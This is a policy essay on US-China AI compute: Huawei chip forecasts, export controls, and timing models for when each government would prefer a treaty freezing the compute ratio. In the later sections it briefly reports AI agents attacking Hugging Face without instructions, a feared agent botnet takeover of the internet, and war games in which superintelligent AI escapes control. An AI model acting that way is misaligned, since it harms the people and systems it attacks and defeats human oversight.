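Huawei has published launch dates for its AI chips through 2029. It is selling the Ascend 950 series now. In September 2026 it moved the 960DT up from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that each generation should have about twice the computing power of the one before.

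Huawei can launch a chip before it is able to make many of them. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Each 950 also provides less compute than the older 910C. Epoch AI rates the 950 at roughly half an H100, while the 910C is rated at 77% of one on paper. Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If all the chips in both periods were 910Cs, the total compute Huawei shipped grew by about 90%. If Huawei had moved entirely from 910Cs to 950s, total compute grew by only about a quarter.

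An EUV machine could remove the need for repeated printing and let China make denser chips. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?*, which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype generates EUV light but hasn't produced commercially viable chips. Officials reportedly want working chips between 2028 and 2030, though experts warn that full production could take longer.

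The light source is one reason for caution. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a Chinese device that produces just over 15 watts, which its maker expects to take another three to five years to commercialise. In 2012, Western suppliers' sources delivered up to 11 watts while printing wafers. Several years later, early machines in a newer ASML series used 125 to 150 watts, which Tom's Hardware still considers far too little for high-volume production. The Chinese company also seems to measure its light before collecting it, which would make its source look stronger by comparison. The Shenzhen laboratory may have a better source, but it would also need precise optics and reliable parts.

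### Forecasts of Chinese output

In late 2025, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He multiplied each chip's advertised processing performance by the number he expected the company to make. For Nvidia, he started from 4.5 million chips in 2025 and assumed 50% growth a year, with each new model making up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. For Huawei, he used a median case near the top of the public estimates and a high case with twice as many chips.

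| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips (millions) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei chips, median case (millions) | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei chips, high case (millions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In both cases Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 but still falls further behind Nvidia. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's when McGuire wrote, and under the two companies' roadmaps it would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Including other companies wouldn't change the comparison much. McGuire estimates that Google's AI chips added about 34% to Nvidia's output of compute in 2025, while adding Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would raise Huawei's high-case output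 by about 12%.

Epoch AI reached similar numbers in 2026. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year and to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The optimistic forecasts are mostly about whether China can meet its own demand for AI chips. Wccftech reports a Bernstein forecast that Chinese output will exceed domestic demand, but China could do that and still add far less compute than the United States. Where the forecasts do conflict, they disagree mainly about memory supply. SemiAnalysis expected plenty of wafers but a shortage of memory, so its view of SMIC is compatible with Epoch AI's view of Huawei. Futurum's timetable, in which the next generation of memory arrives in 2027, implies a much faster recovery than Epoch AI's.

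Ruiloba Portilla uses a simpler method based on trends instead of factory output. He doesn't expect China's compute to expand significantly by 2027 under the controls of 2025, and he notes that factories take years to build even after a breakthrough in EUV. If Washington kept limits on chips but made it easier for Chinese companies to rent computing power, he would expect China's training compute to grow by 65% a year, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second. But that increase covers only one year, and two years at 65% would give 5.2 × 10²⁰.

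McGuire's median case has been fairly accurate on the number of chips. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 imply about 1.14 million for the year, slightly above his median of one million and well below his high case. He may have underestimated their quality, because he did not expect the Ascend 960 until late 2027. If half of the two million chips in his median case for 2027 were 960s, with twice the performance of the 950, the total computing power of Huawei's output would be 50% higher, but still only about 1.5% of Nvidia's.

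City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems that each link many 910Cs. McGuire's high case allowed for just under 5,000 such systems by 2027. At 384 chips each, 1,000 systems would hold 384,000 chips, but The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* notes that Huawei didn't say how many chips each system has.

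The surplus Bernstein forecast hasn't appeared yet, given that Huawei and other Chinese designers raised prices during 2026. Ruiloba Portilla's forecast of little growth looks too low for domestic chips, although we can't infer from the rise in Huawei's shipments how much compute China has for training. His more optimistic case has become less likely since Washington restricted rentals in November.

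### Why fast growth can still mean a smaller share

China's share of the two countries' combined compute rises only if its stock grows by a larger percentage than the American stock. The starting stocks used earlier were 14.2 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2.02 million for China. If the United States adds 19.6 million in a year, its stock grows by 138%, and China would have to add 2.8 million to keep the ratio at 7 to 1. IFP projected that China would produce about 630,000 in 2026, so China's share would fall that year even if it produced four times as many.

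Chan cites an estimate that domestic companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone supplied at least 90%. That is a big success for Chinese chipmakers, but replacing an Nvidia chip with a Huawei chip doesn't add to China's total compute, and may reduce it if the Huawei chip is weaker.

Revenue can mislead too, because some of Huawei's growth may come from higher prices. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up 60% from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That would equal about ten days of revenue at Nvidia's data-centre business, which Nvidia's China sales, described in the previous section, imply took in about $109 billion in a single quarter.

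American companies also plan to spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies do. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years. McGuire finds that American cloud companies spend seven times as much as Chinese ones, and cites a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027. If both sides paid the same price for compute, a spending ratio of 9 to 1 would raise the compute ratio above 7 to 1. Chinese buyers probably pay more, which would raise it further.

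But Chinese companies spend little partly because they can't get enough chips. McGuire thinks this is the main reason, and IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us". If CXMT and SMIC solved their production problems, Chinese investment could rise quickly. A forecast that extended today's spending gap would leave out this possibility.

### What Beijing's policies suggest about its expectations

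Beijing is spending as if it expects domestic chipmaking to improve. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, focusing particularly on semiconductors. Chan also mentions a new $138 billion state venture fund, but robotics is one of its main targets and the share going to chips is unclear. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the central government encourages cities to build computing centres moderately ahead of demand.

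The same policies would make sense if Beijing expected a long shortage, because a country that can't rely on imports needs its own factories however slowly they improve. Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips are better evidence of what it expects, because they leave Chinese companies with less compute right away. Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 in 2025 and kept most H200s out of the mainland in 2026.

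IFP reports that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. So Beijing was overruling its own companies. It may have done so because it was confident in domestic supply, feared depending on the United States, or was bargaining.

McGuire thinks that by far the most likely reason Beijing refused the H20 was to persuade Washington to offer a stronger chip. This was a reasonable guess in December 2025, but it implies that Beijing would accept the H200 in large numbers once it became available, and Beijing mostly didn't. It might be holding out for Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, but each better offer it refuses makes bargaining a less convincing explanation.

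Confidence in domestic chips is also a weak explanation. Those chips are scarce, their prices are rising, and The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware. Beijing may be confident about 2030, but it can hardly believe that Huawei can meet demand now.

Fear of dependence explains more of what Beijing has done. It let in small numbers of H200s, which could help where domestic chips are weakest, but kept out enough to protect Huawei's market. Chinese companies could still use many foreign chips abroad, where they wouldn't displace Huawei at home. Tom's Hardware reports a survey in which Chinese companies planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%. Washington has reversed its export policy so often that a Chinese official could see relying on Nvidia as risky even without much confidence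 in Huawei. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, cites industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, so this is better evidence of what Beijing wants Washington to believe than of what will happen.

The refusals also suggest that Beijing doesn't expect a compute freeze soon. A government preparing for one would import every chip it could before the baseline date. Leaving H200s in Hong Kong gives up compute now to help Huawei grow, which is worthwhile only if Huawei has time to grow before a freeze. If negotiations became serious, a sudden rise in imports would suggest that Beijing had begun to care about an early date.

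### Beijing's preferred date in three cases

The following hypothetical cases leave out imported and smuggled chips to isolate the effect of Chinese production. Each country starts with the stock given above. The United States adds 19.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year and increases its additions by half every year. China adds 6% as much as the United States in each of the first two years. Its first-year addition is about 1.2 million, roughly what Chinese factories might make at the pace of early 2026.

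In a lasting shortage, China keeps adding 6% as much compute each year as the United States. In a slow catch-up, this share stays at 6% through year 3, reaches 10% in year 4, and then rises by 5 percentage points a year to 30%. With an early breakthrough in lithography, it reaches 12% in year 3, 25% in year 4, 40% in year 5 and 50% after that. The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Its two rows on value use the earlier timing model with a 10% discount rate, and express each choice as a constant share held from today.

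| | Lasting shortage | Slow catch-up | Early breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| End of year 1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| End of year 2 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| End of year 3 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| End of year 4 | 15.0 | 12.2 | 6.5 |
| End of year 6 | 15.9 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| End of year 10 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Value to China of freezing now | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Value to China of freezing in year 10 | 6.6% | 14.7% | 22.5% |
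| Beijing's best date | Now | Now or after recovery | After the breakthrough has paid off |

In a lasting shortage, Beijing should sign immediately. After two years it would have much less reason to hurry, because it would already have lost most of what it was going to lose.

With an early breakthrough, Beijing does better by waiting the full ten years at discount rates below about 39%, even though the share falls first. But a lot would have to go right. If year 1 is 2027, Chinese factories would have to double their additions relative to American ones in 2029, and the reported target for the first working EUV chips is 2028 to 2030. Better memory yields could produce some of that increase without EUV, though probably not all of it.

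China's slow catch-up in chipmaking gives Beijing a choice about when to freeze the ratio. Huawei's low point comes from running out of foreign parts before domestic ones can replace them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and expected the supply to run out within nine months. Huawei's stockpile of Korean memory is also finite. The worst time for Beijing to sign is the end of year 3, so it can either freeze the ratio earlier, before the shortage affects China's installed stock, or accept a fall to 14.1 to 1 and wait for domestic memory and better yields to bring the ratio back.

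In the slow catch-up scenario, Beijing does better by waiting than by freezing immediately if its discount rate is below about 17%. After a year, the ratio has risen from 7.0 to 10.6, so Beijing has less left to lose by waiting and just as much to regain, and the threshold rises to about 48%. Its chance to freeze the ratio before China's position worsens could therefore be gone within about a year, perhaps before negotiators have agreed on how to count chips.

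Beijing also has to judge which of three cases it is in: a lasting shortage, a slow catch-up or an early breakthrough. At a discount rate of 10%, if the only possibilities are a slow catch-up and a lasting shortage, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if Beijing thinks the catch-up is at least 72% likely. If the possibilities are an early breakthrough and a lasting shortage, a 37% chance of the breakthrough is enough. Beijing would gain little by postponing the decision until the answer is obvious, because the first two years look the same in all three cases.

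Forecasts suggest that China's chip production will fall short over the next few years. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030, and even if China doubled its own output, it would fall short of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it would need in the first year to keep its share of compute. If Beijing cared mainly about that share over the next five years, this evidence suggests it should want a freeze now. Its import policy makes more sense if it is planning for the 2030s or isn't thinking about a freeze at all.

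Chip imports could keep China from falling as far behind at its low point. Letting in the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would leave the ratio at 8.9 after the first year instead of 10.6. Beijing would then have less to lose by waiting, but it would also give Nvidia some of the sales that Huawei needs to improve.

Beijing would need Washington's agreement to freeze the ratio early. If Washington also expected a slow catch-up, it would prefer to wait until the end of year 3, when China's share would be lowest. By then Beijing would want to wait for the recovery. An early agreement would be easier to reach if Washington expected an earlier recovery than Beijing did.

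## What do officials, companies and researchers say about when to agree?

The preferred dates given so far are inferred from chip forecasts. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly endorsed freezing a compute ratio on any date. Most of the public argument about timing comes from AI companies and researchers, and it is usually about slowing AI down, which a frozen ratio wouldn't do by itself. Some want the United States to extend its lead before negotiating with China, while others want an agreement within a few years, before companies build AI that nobody can control.

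### What the two governments have said

Both governments reacted in September 2026 to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under his three-step plan, leading AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

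President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The remark fits the timing model, since a president who expects the American share of compute to keep rising has a reason to wait. Trump's export policy fits it less well. He approved H200 sales that could have cut the American lead substantially, and a government waiting for a better ratio wouldn't sell its rival chips that make the ratio worse. It seems more likely that he sees no need for a limit at any ratio.

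The Chinese commerce ministry described Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. Amodei is a businessman, but the ministry treated his essay as American policy. Its remark is about American motives, so it is little evidence of what limits China would accept, or when.

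The state-run Global Times published responses from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

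None of the three proposed a date, but Xiang's objection implies that if Washington restricts chips now and negotiates later, the baseline moves in its favour in the meantime. In the earlier scenario where controls tighten and hold, the ratio rises from 7.0 to 10.3 in two years, cutting China's share from 12.5% to 8.8%. If Beijing believed that forecast and cared only about its share, it should have proposed an immediate freeze. Its hostility suggests that it expects the controls to fail, or that it doesn't trust any American proposal that comes with controls attached.

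### Extending the lead first

Four months earlier, Anthropic had made the case for a larger lead in *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls, and Chinese AI is only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that the chance to secure the larger lead "will not necessarily remain open for long". Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead".

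Judging by chip production alone, the window for an agreement doesn't seem to be closing. Anthropic cites the same figures as McGuire's high case, in which Huawei falls further behind Nvidia through 2027. If Chinese companies could get chips only from Huawei, and American companies bought most of Nvidia's, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise as long as those figures held.

Anthropic also cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China. If the ratio today is 10 to 1, reaching 11 to 1 would raise the American share of the two countries' combined compute by less than one percentage point. If it is 7 to 1, the gain would be about four points. If it is 14 to 1, as Epoch's ownership data suggest, the American share would fall. So this projection is weak support for waiting unless the current ratio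 is near the low end of the estimates.

Anthropic's window depends more on copying and on American policy. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow American work so closely. A lead of that size would already be within Anthropic's target range, and is consistent with the rough rule that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of a year or two.

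If these estimates are right, the United States could get most of the lead Anthropic wants without changing the compute ratio. Freezing the ratio wouldn't stop distillation, so American models could still be only half a year ahead even if the United States kept a tenfold advantage in chips. This may be partly why Anthropic recommends controls and enforcement rather than a treaty on chips.

Anthropic's two futures resemble the earlier cases in which controls hold or loosen, so they imply opposite conclusions about when to freeze the ratio. Anthropic proposes that Washington tighten controls, which would change the trend in the ratio rather than stop it by treaty. This makes sense for a country that determines the trend, but it depends on future presidents and Congresses keeping the policy.

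### How Amodei's urgency affects the order

Amodei's essay makes waiting harder to justify. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks slowing down for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Coordination with China is his third step, but he writes that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

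If Chinese companies could build such a swarm soon after American ones, his forecast would imply that an agreement with Beijing is needed within a year or so. Building a bigger American lead would take longer than that. Amodei can reasonably reply that American companies are ahead and will reach the danger first, so slowing them down deals with the most urgent problem. But the extra year or two he wants is longer than ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, so Chinese developers could catch up during the slowdown if they kept going at full speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and backs limits on chips, equipment and distillation.

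He therefore wants American companies to improve their models more slowly, but instead of freezing the compute ratio, he wants controls to keep moving it in America's favour. A Chinese official could see this as an offer to negotiate after the most important question has been settled.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls and a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Export controls would weaken its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown could help whichever company was ahead when it began. But Sam Altman also responded favourably, and Karpf thinks his company, OpenAI, is behind Anthropic. Altman might want time to catch up, or he might share the concern.

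The forecast for Huawei is easier to trust because it comes from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's claim that talks with China will go best when America has a large lead serves the company's interests more, and its paper offers no historical example. The missile freeze proposed in 1964 is evidence against the claim, because the United States had a large lead when it made the offer and the Soviets refused.

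### Slowing down without waiting for China

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead. Chinese companies learn from American models, published research, stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less new work to learn from, so the gap might barely change.

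Cutting the compute available to American companies would shrink the US lead more, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If every tenfold increase in compute adds one step, the United States is one step ahead at a ratio of 10 to 1. Giving up half its compute would lower the ratio to 5 to 1 and the lead to about 0.7 steps (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7), a loss of only about 30%. This estimate ignores differences in research and skill. American companies would also have fewer chips to serve customers.

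How the United States slows AI development affects the compute ratio that a later freeze would lock in. If it bought fewer chips, China's share would be larger when negotiations began. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a different rule in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. American AI companies would use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, instead of roughly half for each. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. The rule would not change the compute ratio, so the United States could adopt it immediately without entering negotiations at a worse ratio.

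If the United States can slow down alone, much of the dispute over when to agree becomes less urgent. Kokotajlo now thinks it would have been better to recommend domestic regulation first and a deal only if China then raced ahead. The weakness of this approach is that China would not have to accept any limits. Chinese companies might also depend less on American research as they improve, so a slowdown that was safe in 2027 might not be safe several years later.

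### The case for a deal by 2029

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also published the most detailed proposal for a deal. *AI 2040* calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The two countries open their AI research to each other and continue to develop AI more slowly. The interview describes a president making the decision in 2028 or 2029.

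Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* explains why the group behind the plan thinks China would accept it. He says Beijing would share American worries about AI and would also know that it was losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Alexander wrote a small part of Plan A, so his account is well informed but not independent.

The two countries would be tied in what their AI can do, but could still have different numbers of chips. Both would raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. Kokotajlo says that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but "lock in a bit of a compute advantage". America could then run more AI systems than China, though not more capable ones. He considers giving up the lead in algorithms a serious concession to Beijing. He has no firm view on exactly how much compute each side should get.

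A deal in 2029 looks late by Kokotajlo's forecast. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so there is about an even chance that the process he most wants to prevent would already be under way. His group has run about 100 war games, in which the players often agree to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligent system has escaped control. The games are limited evidence about governments, because they involve informed players responding to an invented crisis, but they suggest that governments could act too late if they wait for proof of danger.

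The date would also be awkward for Beijing if the deal fixed the compute ratio. In the earlier slow catch-up case, with 2027 as the first year, the ratio is worst for China at the end of 2029, at 14.1 to 1. American algorithms might make up for that, but only if Beijing cared more about the quality of its AI than about its share of chips.

The baseline would matter even if the deal later collapsed. Under Plan A, each country could then destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, returning both to roughly the compute they had before. A state that signed at a bad ratio would therefore be stuck with it both during the deal and after a collapse.

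### Why bad news for China might not produce a deal

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and so prefer no deal for now. This is his inference, and Beijing hasn't given it as a reason. He can imagine them changing their minds if they come to fear losing control of AI, or if they realise that American compute will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

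These two changes would affect Washington differently. If China's chip industry did worse than expected, Beijing would have more reason to sign, but Washington would have less, because it could expect a better ratio by waiting. Fear of losing control of AI could make both want an agreement at the same time. In the earlier timing model, one side's gain in share is the other's loss, so a shared forecast can't produce an agreement without an additional reason, such as the danger of AI.

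In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) use a footrace to explain why the leader may be reluctant to agree. The winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably race an opponent who has ten miles to go, but two runners who start at the same distance should agree to cancel the race.

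Numbers show how this could work for two states. Count the present situation as 0, winning as a gain of 1 and losing as a loss of 4. If a state's chance of winning is p, racing is worth

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

so it prefers a truce when its chance is below 80%.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the other state | Who prefers a truce |
|---|---|---|---|
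| 95% | 0.75 | −3.75 | Only the other state |
| 85% | 0.25 | −3.25 | Only the other state |
| 70% | −0.50 | −2.50 | Both |
| 50% | −1.50 | −1.50 | Both |

The result holds only if losing would hurt a state much more than winning would help it. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the state with the better chance of winning would always want to race. Goldstein and Salib also consider races in which each extra bit of lead is worth more than the last, for example because better AI helps build even better AI faster. They think it is then rational for a state to race harder the further ahead it is.

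This conflicts with Anthropic's view that a large lead improves the prospects for talks. A large lead gives Washington more leverage over Beijing, as Anthropic expects, but it also makes Washington less inclined to use it to get a truce. Being far ahead would help an American government that wanted an agreement regardless, but one that cared only about winning would probably not negotiate seriously until its lead had shrunk.

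By then China might think it was about to take the lead and no longer want a truce at the old ratio. Goldstein and Salib compare the two countries' positions at a single moment, so their argument doesn't show what a leader should do if it expects a closer race later. The timing model suggests it should try to agree before its lead shrinks. In the table, a leader with an 85% chance today that expects 70% next year would race if it had to decide now, but would regret waiting a year.

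Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that the plan appeals to Beijing because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can add or remove concessions until both sides are satisfied. That works only if each government values avoiding the danger enough to accept less than it hopes to win from racing. Friedman is right that facing a common danger doesn't settle how the two governments should divide the compute.

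Some proposals would give up the American lead in chips entirely. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes that the United States and China set up a joint laboratory called OpenSeek and divide the compute that runs its models roughly equally. A country with nine-tenths of the compute would be unlikely to accept this unless it was much more afraid of the race than Washington now appears to be.

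People who think superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe have less reason to care about the ratio. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds roughly that view. They warn that chips will become harder to track, which is a reason to sign early whichever country is gaining. Kokotajlo adds that if smuggling continues, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are, so it couldn't prove that it was complying. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. Anthropic also wants much stricter enforcement, so people who disagree about when to negotiate can still agree that smuggling should be stopped now.

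### Timing, distrust and disbelief

The United States and China may have no agreement because of their chip forecasts, because they distrust each other, or because they don't believe AI is dangerous enough to need limits. All three explanations roughly fit what has happened so far, but each implies that something different would change each government's mind.

If timing is the main obstacle to a freeze, improvements in Chinese memory yields would probably make Beijing less interested in one and Washington more interested. If distrust is the main obstacle, better inspections or relaxed controls should matter more. If the governments don't believe in the danger, accidents and new capabilities should have the largest effect.

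The most visible recent changes of mind followed evidence of danger. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He says he wants to slow down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Neither reason has much to do with the compute ratio. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration also went quickly from opposing AI regulation to stopping the deployment of an Anthropic model, because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. That decision covered only one model, and Trump still refused a general slowdown in September.

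There is less evidence of a similar change in China. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously. Anthropic reports that more researchers in China's AI companies and policy circles are worried about safety, but that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. A company can test its models without publishing the results, so this is weak evidence of what the government believes.

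Beijing also may not be racing towards superintelligence in the way many Americans assume. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of such a race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It argues that the idea of a race may misrepresent China's priorities. If so, Beijing could be expanding its chip industry for ordinary economic reasons and to depend less on foreign suppliers. It would then have little interest in a compute freeze now, even if it expected its share of compute to fall.

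## When does waiting cost the growing side more than it gains?

In the timing model so far, a state with a growing share of compute always gains by delaying a freeze. But if unrestricted AI development could end in disaster, each year of delay adds to that risk. The growing state might then do better to sign early at a worse ratio.

### Adding a risk of disaster

The timing model can include this risk, although the result is still only an illustration and not a published finding. Suppose a disaster would leave both states with nothing, that it strikes at a rate of h a year until they sign, and that a freeze would remove the risk. A rate of 5% means a 4.9% chance of disaster within a year. The chance of getting through t years safely is e^(−ht), so the value of a freeze in year T becomes

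V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−(r+h)t) s(t) dt + e^(−(r+h)T) s(T)/r.

Moving the freeze slightly later changes this at the rate

V′(T) = e^(−(r+h)T) [s′(T) − h s(T)]/r.

The first term in the brackets is the share a state gains by waiting, and the second is the share it puts at risk. A state should therefore wait only while s′(T)/s(T), the proportional growth rate of its share, is greater than h.

The discount rate r doesn't appear in this condition because an impatient leader discounts the gain and the risk equally. Risks that continue whether or not the states sign also cancel out, so h covers only the danger that a freeze would remove. A freeze would remove very little danger if it fixed only the ratio and let total compute grow. It could remove much more if it also limited total compute or what developers do with it.

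*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes an earlier rule of this kind, from Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to launch superintelligence. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

### What the rule implies at 10 to 1

The rule gives very different results for the two countries. In the table, each country expects the ratio to move in its favour by a factor of two within a year. The growth rates are logarithmic, so they are directly comparable with h.

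| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio after one year | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Change in its share | 90.9% to 95.2% | 9.1% to 16.7% |
| Growth of its share | 4.7% | 61% |
| Equivalent chance of disaster within the year | 4.5% | 45% |

The United States should freeze the ratio now if the removable risk is above 4.7% a year, even though it expects to double its advantage. It already has most of the compute, so it has little left to gain. Even if China's compute disappeared, the American share would grow by only 9.5%. China should wait unless the risk is above 61% a year, because its share is small and could nearly double.

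If the ratio is heading for 20 to 1, China's share is shrinking, so Beijing already has a reason to sign a freeze. Both governments could then want an early freeze if it would remove a risk of 5% a year. If the ratio is heading for 5 to 1, the United States wants to sign, but China would do so only if it were extremely worried about AI.

It is hard to estimate h. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Neither estimate specifies a time frame. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is a rate of about 1.1% a year, and a 25% chance spread over five years is about 5.8% a year. Washington should wait at the lower rate and sign a freeze now at the higher one. If a freeze would remove only half the risk, Washington should wait at either rate.

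A freeze might also remove the risk only for a while. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without making other countries stop too, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The 61% figure for China applies only if its share starts growing immediately. In the earlier cases based on Chinese chipmaking, the share first falls for two or three years, so waiting exposes China to the risk during the decline as well as the recovery. With a 10% discount rate, a removable risk of about 9% a year would be enough to make an immediate freeze better for China than waiting for the early breakthrough, and about 2% would be enough in the slow catch-up. China would be much harder to persuade once the breakthrough had begun. Its share would grow by 43% in year 4 alone, so only a risk above that rate would justify signing at the start of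 that year.

### If governments value the ratio instead

The analysis so far assumes that each state values its share of the combined compute. A government might instead consider an advantage twice as large to be twice as valuable. Moving from 10:1 to 20:1 would then increase the value to the United States by 69% in logarithmic terms, instead of 4.7%. In that case, Washington should wait unless it expects at least a 50% chance of disaster that year. China's threshold would rise only from 61% to 69%.

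The argument that the United States should sign early therefore depends heavily on what the two countries use compute for. Share is probably the better measure if they are competing for parts of a fixed total, such as the world market for AI services. The ratio may be better if a country's military advantage keeps growing as it can run more AI systems for each one its rival runs.

A third possibility is that governments care about how far ahead their AI is. If each tenfold advantage in compute gives one step of capability, as in the earlier rough calculation, raising the ratio from 10:1 to 20:1 increases the lead from 1 step to 1.3. The American threshold would then be about 26% a year, still far above the rates implied by the experts' figures, so this case would favour waiting.

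### When the other side can race too

The rule also assumes that the other state will sign whenever the growing state is ready. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

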